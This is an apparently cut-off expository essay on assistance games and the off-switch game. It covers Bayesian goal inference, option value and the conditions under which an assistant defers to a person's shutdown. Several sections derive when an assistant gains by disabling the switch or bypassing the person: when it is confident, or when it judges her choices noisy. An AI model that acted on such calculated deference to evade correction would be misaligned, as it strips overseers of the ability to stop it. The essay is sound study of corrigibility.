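# How uncertainty about human goals in assistance games yields option-preserving behavior

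## Assistance games and agents that do not know their objective

An assistance game is a mathematical model of one agent helping another. One player, the person, knows what she wants, and the other, the assistant, has to get it for her without knowing what it is. Researchers in AI and robotics use the model to work out how a machine should act on incomplete instructions, and some also see it as a way to build very capable machines that stay under human control.

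A household example shows the structure of an assistance game. A woman leaving for the weekend tells her robot to clear the papers off her desk. The papers may be waste or the only copy of something she is writing. She hasn't said which, probably because it didn't occur to her to. The robot can put them in the recycling, which goes out that evening, or leave them in a box in the hall.

An engineer who builds the robot in the usual way gives it a fixed objective, say a reward for a clear desk minus a small penalty for time spent. The robot then chooses the recycling bin because it is quicker than the box. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this design, in which people define the objective and the machine pursues it, the standard model. He objects that people can seldom write their objectives down completely and correctly. *Cooperative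 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues that making a machine better at pursuing its objective makes the problem worse, because a more capable system is better at exploiting the gap between the goal someone wrote down and the goal they meant.

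The alternative is to design the robot so that it does not know exactly what the woman wants. Its fixed objective is still to do what is best for her, but that depends on a quantity it has not observed, the reward parameter, usually written θ. In the desk case, θ has two possible values, "the papers are waste" and "she wants the papers". The robot does not adopt her wants as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

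### The pieces of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by listing its parts, and later papers mostly keep the list:

- a set of states of the world (where the papers, the bin and the box are);
- a set of acts for the person and another for the assistant, which need not be the same;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the two players' acts;
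- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, of which one, θ, is the true one, and only the person sees it;
- a reward function R, which turns the state, both acts and θ into a number that both players receive;
- a prior, which is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ that both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a random draw of the initial state and θ from the prior. At each step, both players observe the state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. The assistant's choices can depend only on the states and actions so far, not on its payoffs, so it has to infer θ.

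Other versions change the timing or the setting. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), the person moves first, and the assistant sees her move before it chooses. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to language-based assistants that get ambiguous requests. The state includes the conversation so far, the actions include questions and answers, θ is a plain-language description of what the user meant, and the reward includes a penalty for the burden on the user of reading and answering a question. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets θ, which is fixed in the original game, change from round to round.

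Because the assistant and the person share a reward, the person has a reason to show the assistant what she wants, and the assistant has a reason to find out. The designer therefore doesn't have to add teaching or learning as separate goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the two players can reach the best possible joint result by considering only the current state and the assistant's current beliefs about θ.

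### What the person's behavior reveals

Those beliefs start out as the prior. Each time the person acts, the assistant revises them by Bayes' rule into a posterior, its probabilities over θ after the evidence:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × P(act | θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the assistant multiplies, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The last factor is how likely the person would be to act as she did if θ were the truth, so the assistant needs a model of the person. The common choice is a noisily rational person, who usually picks the better option and errs more often when less is at stake. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this form of it for inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working back from behavior to the reward behind it:

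P(a | θ) = exp(β·Q(a; θ)) / Σ exp(β·Q(a′; θ)), summing over all her possible acts a′

Here Q(a; θ) is the total reward she can expect after act a if θ is true, and β measures how reliable she is. At β = 0 she acts at random and her behavior tells the assistant nothing. As β grows she settles on her best acts. (Papers disagree on the direction. In the off-switch paper that comes up below, β measures her noise, so 0 stands for a perfect chooser.)

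In the desk example, suppose the robot starts out 90% sure that the papers are waste. Before she leaves, the woman opens a window and sets a paperweight on the pile. Suppose the effort takes away 1 point, and keeping the papers from blowing about is worth 3 points if she wants them and nothing if she doesn't. Using the paperweight then scores 2 if she wants the papers and −1 if she doesn't, against 0 for not bothering. With β = 1, the formula gives an 88% chance that she uses the paperweight if she wants the papers and a 27% chance if they are waste. By Bayes' rule, seeing her use it lowers the robot's confidence that the papers are waste from 90% to about 73%. If the robot assumed she was perfectly rational, its confidence would drop to zero, because a perfectly rational woman would never weigh down waste paper.

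A high β is often not the most informative setting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a navigation task in which a person teaches by demonstration, and the assistant did best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise. If it expects perfect behavior, many values of θ predict the same best route, so she cannot show it which one is hers.

Lazarski and Fisac use toy blocks to show how badly this can go. A person and a robot are building one of two four-block shapes, with two blocks already stacked. If she wants the first shape, the only good next move is to put a block at the side. If she wants the second, the side and the top are equally good. Suppose she wants the first and puts a block at the side. That move is twice as likely under the first goal as under the second, so by Bayes' rule it only doubles the odds of the first shape. A robot that began with a 25% belief in the first shape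 ends at 40% and finishes the wrong one. Putting the block on top would have ruled out her own goal. When the robot starts with more than two-thirds of its belief on the wrong shape, no move of hers can get it to build the right one. They propose a better model of the person, in which the robot assumes that she picks her moves partly for what it will conclude from them.

### When not knowing makes no difference

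So far the uncertain robot looks like a different kind of machine from the one with a fixed objective. Under one condition the two behave identically. Suppose the woman has gone, there was no paperweight, and nobody can reach her. The robot gives 90% to waste, and the two possible reward functions look like this, in arbitrary units:

| Act | Papers are waste | She wants them | Average at 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
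| Recycle | 10 | −30 | 6 |
| Box | 4 | 6 | 4.2 |

The robot recycles the papers because the average reward is 6, compared with 4.2 for boxing them, and it runs a one-in-ten risk of destroying her work. A second robot with no uncertainty, and fixed rewards of 6 for recycling and 4.2 for boxing, also recycles. If the probability of waste falls to 80%, the averages become 2 and 4.4, and the uncertain robot boxes the papers. A robot with fixed rewards of 2 and 4.4 does the same. (The switch comes at six-sevenths, about 86%.) A bad enough outcome, here the −30, can make an uncertain robot careful, but an engineer could get exactly the same care by giving a robot the averages as fixed rewards.

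Ramachandran and Amir prove this for sequences of acts of any length. A plan determines how often, on average, the agent will be in each state, and the plan's value is the sum of each state's reward times its frequency. Averaging the possible rewards before computing this sum gives the same result as averaging the sums afterward. So the plan that is best for the average reward also has the best average value, and the agent gains nothing by keeping track of the whole distribution over rewards.

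The proof requires the frequencies to be the same whichever reward is the true one, which holds as long as nothing the agent will ever see depends on θ. If the robot can message the woman, the frequencies differ, because it recycles the papers if they are waste and boxes them if she wants them. Its expected reward is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, against 6 for recycling without asking. The robot programmed with the average rewards gains nothing from the message, because its rewards are 6 for recycling and 4.2 for boxing whatever she replies. The two robots therefore behave differently when they can message her, although they behave identically when they can't.

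Russell uses this to distinguish his model from the standard one. An agent can average away uncertainty about the objective only when no further evidence about it can arrive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the same observation and adds that a person reaching for the switch is evidence about θ. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turn the comparison into a rule for when to ask. Their assistant estimates the reward it would get by acting after an answer, subtracts a penalty for the question and the answer, and asks only if the result is higher than the reward for acting now. If the penalty is 1 point for annoying the woman with a message, the robot compares 8.6 with 6 and asks.

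In an example from the original paper on the game, a person makes two office supplies while the assistant watches, and then the assistant makes a batch alone: 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose the assistant starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely, she makes two staples, and it takes this to mean that θ is below a third. No more evidence is coming, so it should act as if θ were the average of the remaining values, one-sixth. Ninety staples are then worth 75, the mixed batch 50, and 90 paperclips 15.

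While she is still making her two items, though, the assistant can learn from what she makes, and she can choose with that in mind. If her θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out that in optimal play she still makes one of each. She gives up 0.02, but the assistant then makes the mixed batch, which is worth 50 to her. If she had made two staples, it would have made ninety more, worth 45.9.

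### Where the framework came from

The idea of an assistant that cannot observe the goal predates the worry about control. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, by Fern and Tadepalli, introduced the name "hidden-goal" decision process for this problem. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives the full account, using everyday goals such as cooking a particular dish or reaching a folder on a computer. The assistant watches the person, estimates the goal, and offers shortcuts. The model treats the person as part of the environment, following a fixed pattern of behavior that "need not be optimal in any sense". Her actions give the assistant evidence about her goal, but she never chooses them to teach it.

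The 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player in the game. It came out of a line of thinking that a LessWrong retrospective, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, sketches in its crudest form: collect a huge record of human behavior, infer from it a reward function that represents human values, and train an AI to maximize that function. The paper identified two faults in having a robot infer a person's reward and adopt it as its own. If the person wants coffee, the robot would learn to want coffee for itself. The inference also assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it.

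"Assistance game" has become the broader term for what was first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Hadfield-Menell treats CIRL as the base case, with one person and one assistant. For years, researchers solved only tiny games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier work used around ten or fewer possible reward parameters, while its own environment has about 10^400.

Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper, made the broader case for assistance games. In conference slides, Russell (2017) summarized it in three ideas: the robot's only objective is to realize human values, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behavior is the best source of information about them. In the later essay, Russell writes "preferences" instead of "values". He also claims that assistance games have properties that interest people worried about control, such as that the robot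 defers to human control actions and meddles as little as possible with things whose value it doesn't know.

The argument for those properties is that an assistant in such a game expects to learn more about θ, so it will prefer acts it can take back, ask before doing anything drastic, and let the person switch it off, without anyone having to add a penalty. Critics accept the mathematics but object that these incentives depend on the assistant expecting to learn more. For a robot that would otherwise recycle, messaging the woman is worth 36 points times the probability that she wants the papers. That is 3.6 points when the robot is 90% sure they are waste, but 0.036 when it is 99.9% sure, which is too little to justify bothering her with a message. Since optimal play depends on the past only through the posterior, an assistant that has learned all it expects to learn has no further reason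 to defer, a problem known as fully updated deference. The calculation is the same whether the robot's 99.9% confidence is well founded or it is wrong about what she wants.

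## Why expected learning favors reversible actions

Suppose an assistant clearing out a garage finds a taped-up box. Based on what it knows of the owner, it assigns a probability of 0.8 that she wants the box gone, in which case discarding it is worth 10 to her. With probability 0.2, the box holds letters she treasures, and discarding it is worth −30. Keeping the box is worth 0 either way. The assistant can also phone the owner, who will know the answer, but interrupting her reduces the payoff by 1.

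Discarding the box now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If the assistant asks first, it discards the box only when she wants it gone. That is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 7, where the 1 is the penalty for asking, so the assistant asks. If nobody can reach her, discarding is worth 2 and keeping is worth 0, so the assistant discards the box, even though there is still a one-in-five chance that the letters are inside.

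The assistant can keep the box today and still discard it tomorrow, but discarding it is irreversible because the letters can't be recovered from the dump, whatever the assistant learns later. The phone call is useful only because the box is still there when the answer comes. Option value is the gain from being able to choose later, with more knowledge, instead of committing now. Here it is 7 − 2 = 5.

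Write p for the probability that she wants the box gone. Discarding now is worth 10p − 30(1 − p), and asking first is worth 10p − 1. The 10p appears in both, so asking beats discarding exactly when

30(1 − p) > 1

The left side is the harm that asking prevents, and the right side is the loss from asking. The inequality holds until p reaches 29/30, or about 97%. Asking is also better than keeping the box for good only if 10p is more than 1, so when p is below 10%, the assistant keeps the box and doesn't call.

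| Probability she wants it gone | Discard now | Keep | Ask first | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −28 | 0 | −0.5 | Keep |
| 50% | −10 | 0 | 4 | Ask |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 6.5 | Ask |
| 80% | 2 | 0 | 7 | Ask |
| 95% | 8 | 0 | 8.5 | Ask |
| 99% | 9.6 | 0 | 8.9 | Discard |

The assistant asks before throwing things out while 30(1 − p) − 1 is positive, and stops asking once p reaches about 97%. Both behaviors follow from this calculation, without a separate rule for either.

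The owner would often want the assistant to stop asking. Suppose the garage holds a hundred boxes and the assistant is 99% sure that each one contains no letters. Calling her separately about each box would do 100 units of harm through interruptions and save, on average, one box of letters worth 30 units. But that assumes the 99% is accurate. If ten of the boxes hold letters, not calling spares her 100 units of interruptions but loses her letters worth 300.

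### The value of free information

The reason asking helps, leaving its price aside, is a general inequality. Let U(a, θ) be the value of act a when the reward parameter is θ. Then

E[max U(a, θ)] ≥ max E[U(a, θ)]

where E averages over θ and max picks the best act. On the left the agent learns θ and then chooses; on the right it chooses and then finds out. The proof takes one step. Take whichever act is best on average. For each value of θ, the best act for that θ is at least as good as this one, so the average of the best acts is at least as good too. In the garage the left side is 8 and the right side is 2. The gap of 6 is the 0.2 chance of letters times the 30 they are worth.

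The inequality also covers partial evidence. Suppose nobody can reach the owner, but the box has a faded label, either "junk" or "letters", that is right 70% of the time whatever is inside. If it reads "letters", the chance of letters rises from 20% to about 37%, which makes the expected value of discarding negative, so the assistant keeps the box. If it reads "junk", the assistant discards it. Checking the label first gives an expected value of 3.8, compared with 2 without checking. If the label is right only 55% of the time, discarding is still slightly better than keeping even when it reads "letters". The assistant would then discard the box whatever the label said, so checking it adds no value.

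In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule never lowers its own expected utility by looking at free evidence before it chooses, and raises it if there is any chance that the evidence will change its choice. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends the proof to evidence that is itself uncertain, such as a label read in poor light.

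"Free" here means that looking uses up nothing the agent values and does not change how the available acts turn out. The theorem also assumes a particular kind of agent, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, rejects the unrestricted conclusion as plainly false.

### Wild land and open menus

Economists worked out the link between learning and irreversibility long before anyone applied it to machines. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a planner who could permanently develop a tract of wild land now or later, but didn't yet know how much people would come to value the wilderness. They showed that a planner who takes future learning into account should be slower to develop than one who ignores it, even if the planner is risk-neutral. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year, that an agent that expects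 more information before its later choices takes a less irreversible position today. This became known as the irreversibility effect.

The extra value of preserving the land is called "quasi-option value", which OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Investment theorists use "option value" for something slightly different, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) relates the two. The quasi-option value is what learning is worth given that the planner preserves the land, while the investment theorists' option value is the net gain from preserving it when the planner expects to learn more. In the garage example, the quasi-option value is 6, because her answer raises the value of a kept box from 2 to 8. The option value is 5, the gain from keeping the box and calling her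 rather than discarding it now, after subtracting 1 for the call.

Even so, waiting is not always best. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives a stopping rule for a firm that can make an irreversible investment now or later. The firm should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting. The same rule applies to the box, with a phone call in place of the delay. A project can be profitable on average today and still be worth postponing, just as discarding the box at 80% has a positive value but is the wrong choice while the owner is near a phone.

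People also seem to behave this way, at least in a laboratory. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) gave subjects a portfolio choice followed by an investment choice and varied how much information they could expect between the two. The results strongly supported Henry's prediction.

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied how someone ranks menus, meaning sets of options from which she will later pick one. A person who is sure of her tastes values a menu by its best item, so if she would rather discard the box, {discard, keep} is worth exactly as much to her as {discard}. Kreps considered people for whom a menu is always at least as good as any part of it, and for whom two menus combined can be strictly better than either one. He proved that such a person chooses as if she were uncertain about her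 future tastes. The same arithmetic applies to the garage assistant, though it is unsure of the owner's tastes rather than its own. With an answer on the way, {discard} is worth 2, {keep} is worth 0, and {discard, keep} is worth 8.

Kreps's theorem derives uncertainty from a preference for open options, whereas an assistance game starts with the uncertainty. The theorem doesn't identify a unique set of possible future tastes, because different sets can produce the same ranking of menus. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, removed most of this ambiguity by letting the person rank a richer collection of menus. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer the shorter menu, like a dieter who would rather the restaurant had no dessert.

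### When expected learning does not favor flexibility

Arrow, Fisher and Henry assumed either an all-or-nothing choice or benefits that rise linearly. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, dropped those assumptions and asked whether expecting a more informative signal makes an agent keep more options open today. In his model, an agent makes a choice, receives a signal about something it doesn't know, and then chooses again. He held the agent's starting beliefs fixed and compared two signals, one more informative than the other in the sense that anyone would do at least as well with it, whatever decision they faced.

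When an irreversible act is all-or-nothing, expecting a better signal never makes the agent keep fewer options open. Committing is worth the same whichever signal is coming, because an agent that has committed can't use the signal. Holding back is worth at least as much with the better signal, so an agent that would hold back for the poorer signal would also hold back for the better one. In the garage example, committing is always worth 2. Holding back is worth 2 with the 55% label, 3.8 with the 70% label and 8 with the owner's own answer, before deducting anything for the call.

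Epstein found the same effect in two cases where the agent chooses an amount. If better information is coming, a planner who can pave any share of some farmland, but can never unpave it, paves less now. Likewise, a manufacturer who can order machines cheaply now or at a higher price later orders fewer now. Better information has this effect only if it could change a later decision. If two possible reports would both lead the planner to pave nothing more, combining them into one doesn't change how much the planner paves today.

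Expecting to learn more doesn't always lead people to save more. Suppose someone has 100 to spend over three periods. Savings carried from the first period to the second keep their value, while savings carried from the second to the third either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal probability. Each extra unit she spends in a period benefits her less than the last, and α measures how quickly that benefit falls. Spending is irreversible, so by the irreversibility effect she should save more in the first period if she expects to learn the return before deciding how much to spend in the second. With α = ½, Epstein's formulas give first-period savings of 71.9 if she won't learn the return in time and 73.8 if she will. With α = 2, the figures are 71.1 and 70.3, so expecting the information makes her save less. With α = 1, the information makes no difference to her first-period savings.

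Information makes the money she carries forward more useful, which is a reason to carry more. It also makes her future better for any given amount carried forward, which is a reason to spend more today if she cares about evenness between periods. The second effect is stronger when α is above 1.

Researchers disagree about how much this damages the irreversibility effect. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) defend it against another of Epstein's cases, in which a firm orders machines now and hires workers once it knows more about prices. Expecting better information can lead the firm to order more or fewer machines, depending on how easily workers can replace them. They argue that the firm moves toward flexibility either way, because a small stock of machines allows a wider range of output if workers can easily replace machines, and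 a large stock does if they can't. This argument depends on measuring flexibility by the range of possible output. The firm can't buy or sell machines later, so a count of its later options would be the same for any order.

They accept two cases as real violations but call them "somewhat special". One is the saver, and they use simulations to trace her behavior to her reluctance to shift spending between periods rather than to her dislike of risk. The other is a numerical example by Freixas and Laffont in which benefits rise and fall like a wave. The description seems fair for the numerical example but less fair for the saver, since economists routinely set α above 1 when they model households.

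The saver's case matters when an assistant manages a quantity for someone, such as a pension or a winter's supply of firewood. If the person has a high α and the assistant shares their reward, it will use up slightly more now when it learns that better information is coming. This exception does not apply to the garage, because a box is either discarded or kept.

### The premises, one at a time

The argument for reversible actions holds only if the assistant will learn something relevant while the choice is still open, can do so without using too much time or other resources, and will be able to act on what it learns.

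If the owner can't be reached, the planner learns nothing by waiting. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an essay from a forum on effective charity, argues that delay can beat acting now only if the later decision will be better informed or the act will become more valuable. A planner who waits ten years without learning anything loses what the land would have earned in that time.

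Sometimes an assistant can get information only by acting irreversibly. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the irreversibility effect can then disappear, and illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms. In the garage, suppose there are ten identical boxes, all junk or all letters with equal probability, and the owner won't answer questions but will certainly complain if something precious goes missing. Discarding one box loses 10 on average. If no complaint comes, which happens half the time, the assistant can safely discard the other nine and gain 90. The whole plan is worth 35 on average, against 0 for keeping everything and −100 for discarding everything at once. An assistant that expected to learn nothing would keep all ten boxes, so here the prospect of learning leads it to destroy something.

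The second premise is about timing. Suppose a pipe bursts and the garage starts to flood while the owner is on a plane. The assistant can drill a drain hole in her floor, which does permanent damage that counts as a loss of 4. If it does nothing, the water will ruin the letters, if there are any, and a 20% chance of losing 30 is an average loss of 6. It can also send a message and wait for her to land, but the damage will be done by then, so asking first loses 7. The best plan is to drill without asking. Drilling is irreversible, but so is the damage from waiting, and waiting has the larger expected loss. Pollution policy has the same structure, since a government that orders new equipment can't get the money back, and one that waits can't easily get the pollution back out of the air. A preference for reversible acts doesn't settle such cases, so the assistant has to compare which options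 each choice rules out.

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. Even an hour spent waiting for a reply can't be recovered. The calculation depends on how hard a mistake is to repair. Suppose the assistant could always fetch the letters back from the dump, so that her loss from a mistake was 5 instead of 30. Asking would then be worthwhile only while 5(1 − p) is more than 1, and at 80% the two sides are equal. The assistant could throw the box out and apologize if necessary. If the loss from a mistake were no greater than the loss from asking, it would never have a reason to ask.

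If the assistant is 80% sure that a box is junk, it should ask about it as long as asking lowers the total reward by no more than 6. But small interruptions add up. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, note that nobody would want a household robot that had to learn how to paint the walls before it would bake a cake. They want an agent that starts on a plan with large effects and pauses for more information only before the step that would destroy option value. (Their version does this by applying a side-effect penalty to individual actions instead of the whole plan.) The garage assistant can do the same without a penalty. It sweeps the floor, sorts the boxes and carries the likely junk to the driveway, all of which it can undo, and calls once before the truck comes. Asking about many boxes in one call also changes the threshold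 for asking. If the assistant is 99% sure, asking about one box prevents an average loss of 0.3, which doesn't justify a call that lowers the reward by 1, but asking about four such boxes prevents an average loss of 1.2, which does.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also think a designer should want an agent to become less cautious as it learns what people want. An agent that protected its ability to serve every conceivable preference would mostly do nothing. Once it is certain of their preferences, it can stop protecting outcomes that nobody would choose.

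The last premise fails when the assistant loses control of the box. If a contractor is going to empty the garage at five o'clock, an answer at six is no use, however easy it is to get. The premise also fails, less obviously, when somebody else will make the later choice. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the box contains letters, nobody can reach the owner, and her nephew will be giving the instructions from tomorrow. He wants the shelf space and will have the box thrown out whatever is in it. Leaving it on the shelf keeps every option open and is worth −10. Locking it in a bank vault today, out of the nephew's reach, is worth 0. Like the dieter, the assistant does better with fewer options because it expects the wrong person to choose if they all stay open.

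## The off-switch game and the incentive to let a person decide

The garage assistant phones the owner because her answer improves its choice. But it can also choose not to phone, and a capable enough assistant can prevent her from interfering. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the off-switch game to work out when an assistant would prefer to let a person decide.

"The Off-Switch Game" responds to a common reply to worries about AI, that people can always turn a machine off and that it won't resist unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do it while it is off, so even without a survival instinct, staying on helps it with that task, as it does with almost any other. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell recalled that this seemed fairly clear to him and to Russell, his adviser, but that other AI researchers weren't recognizing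 it.

### Three choices

The assistant is considering one act, such as discarding the box, and it moves first. It can act without giving the person a chance to intervene, an option that includes disabling the switch. It can announce the act and wait for her to either allow it or switch the assistant off. Or it can switch itself off.

The act is worth U to the person, and U can be negative. She knows U, while the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. Both players receive the same payoff:

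| Assistant's choice | She would allow the act | She would switch the assistant off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Announce and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell explains in the interview that the game gives the assistant a way around her because it is meant to measure the incentive to bypass oversight, which requires an option without oversight. In the dissertation, Hadfield-Menell notes that without the last row, a designer could get an assistant to accept shutdown simply by making shutdown its goal and leaving the person as the only one who can press the switch.

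Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an act worth U. Acting at once is worth E[U] on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth E[π(U)·U], because she either lets the act happen or brings the payoff to 0. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

If Δ is negative, the assistant acts at once when E[U] is positive and switches itself off when E[U] is negative. In the garage box example, with an 80% chance of junk and an owner who always chooses correctly, Δ is 6, the same as the value of free information in the previous section.

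### A person who never errs

Suppose the person allows the act exactly when U is at least 0. Split U into its gains, U⁺ = max(U, 0), and its losses, U⁻ = max(−U, 0), so that U = U⁺ − U⁻. She lets every gain through and stops every loss, so waiting is worth E[U⁺]. Then

Δ = E[U⁺] − max(E[U⁺] − E[U⁻], 0) = min(E[U⁻], E[U⁺])

Neither average can be negative, so Δ can't be either. If the assistant thinks U could be positive or negative, both averages are above zero and so is Δ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this as their first theorem. Deferring avoids the losses she would stop, E[U⁻], when the assistant would otherwise act, and adds the gains she would allow, E[U⁺], when it would otherwise switch itself off.

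The proof holds however confident the assistant is that the act is good, but its confidence affects how large Δ is. Suppose its belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ. Then the average loss is

E[U⁻] = σ·φ(μ/σ) − μ·Φ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of falling below a given value. If σ is 2, the assistant gives a 31% chance that the act is harmful, and Δ is 0.704 − 0.309, or about 0.396. If σ is 0.5, the chance of harm is 2.3%, the likely harms are small, and Δ is about 0.004. The assistant still prefers to wait, but a tiny charge for asking would reverse the preference. A mean of −1 gives the same two figures, because the formula treats gains and losses symmetrically.

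### A person modeled as noise

The theorem requires the person's choice to depend on U. Suppose instead that the assistant expects her to allow the act with a fixed probability p, whatever the act is worth, and to switch the assistant off otherwise. Waiting is then worth p·E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0. With a mean of 1 and p = ½, Δ is −0.5 however uncertain the assistant is about U, so it has an incentive to prevent her from switching it off.

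The assistant has an incentive to let a person decide only if it is uncertain about what the person wants and the person's behavior gives it information about that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues connect the noise case with earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown without resisting or evading them. Soares's group tried to modify an agent's utility function so that the agent would allow shutdown and otherwise behave as before. The best they could get was an agent that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the results differ because Soares's model has no person whose behavior gives the agent information about utility.

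Taking away the assistant's uncertainty removes the incentive too. Suppose the assistant knows that the act is worth exactly u. Then Δ = π(u)·u − max(u, 0), and there are two cases:

- if u is positive, Δ = −u·(1 − π(u)), the loss from her sometimes stopping a good act;
- if u is negative, Δ = −|u|·π(u), the loss from her sometimes allowing a bad one.

Neither can be above zero, and Δ is zero only if she is certain to choose correctly. An assistant that is sure of U is at best indifferent about deferring, and any chance of a mistake on her part gives it a reason to bypass her. (The original paper draws the same conclusion, but the two cases in its formula seem to be printed in swapped order. As printed, they would make Δ positive for a person who errs.)

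### A person who sometimes errs

Real people make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn to a noisily rational person, who allows the act with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here, unlike in the earlier formula, a larger β means more noise, and when β is very large she chooses almost at random. If β is 1, she wrongly stops an act worth 1 about 27% of the time and an act worth 5 less than 1% of the time.

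With a normal belief, Δ splits into two parts. The derivation uses a standard fact about normal distributions, which follows from integration by parts: for any smooth function f,

E[U·f(U)] = μ·E[f(U)] + σ²·E[f′(U)]

Put π in place of f. Waiting is then worth μ·E[π] + σ²·E[π′], where π′ is how fast her probability of allowing the act rises with its value. If μ is positive, the alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ²·E[π′] − μ·(1 − E[π]), and 1 − E[π] is the probability that she switches the assistant off. If μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0, and E[π] is the probability that she allows an act the assistant would have dropped. In both cases she is overruling the assistant's best guess. Calling that a correction gives the second theorem:

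Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(correction)

The subtracted term is what the assistant would lose from corrections if they were unrelated to U, as with a lightning strike. The other term is what it gains because she tends to correct it when it is wrong. That gain grows with the assistant's uncertainty, σ², and with how strongly her choices respond to U. If she were more likely to stop good acts than bad ones, E[π′] would be negative and the assistant would never defer.

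With a mean of 1, the formula gives these values of Δ:

| Assistant's uncertainty (σ) | Perfect chooser | Noisily rational, β = 1 | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.23 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.13 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 1.01 | −0.50 |

For the person with β = 1, the assistant begins to defer when σ reaches about 1.4. Below that, it expects her mistakes to do more harm than its own.

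Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They write that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Suppose a safe trip is worth 10, the car's uncertainty is σ = 1 and the toddler's noise is β = 20. The child would stop the car about 38% of the time, an expected loss of nearly 3.8, and the information in the child's choices is worth only 0.01. Δ is about −3.76, so the car should keep the switch out of reach. With an adult passenger whose β is 1, showing the switch would lose less than a thousandth of a point. Hadfield-Menell also applies the argument to adults, because someone who has stopped watching the road and suddenly has to take over may, for a few seconds, make worse choices than the car's best guess.

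Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, called this calculated deference. The assistant weighs how much it learns from the person's wish to stop it against how sure it is of its own plan. This made him uneasy because the assistant could be wrong about what he wants or how his choices reflect it, and some mistakes can't be undone. He would have preferred an assistant that did as he asked, even when it thought he was wrong.

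The assistant also has to estimate β, and an error in either direction causes a loss. Suppose σ is 0.5. An assistant that mistakes a noisy person (β = 1) for a perfect chooser defers to her and loses 0.23 on average, while one that mistakes a perfect chooser for a noisy person bypasses her and loses only 0.004 on average. But bypassing a perfect chooser can lose any amount, depending on how bad the act turns out to be. When a noisily rational person wrongly stops an act worth U, the average loss is U/(1 + exp(U/β)), which is never more than 0.28β because she rarely errs when a lot is at stake. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell leaned toward assuming that the person is more reliable than she is, but called the question "non-trivial" because misplaced trust can also cause losses.

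The limit of 0.28β holds only if her mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. Someone who panics in emergencies doesn't fit that model.

### How uncertain should a designer make the assistant?

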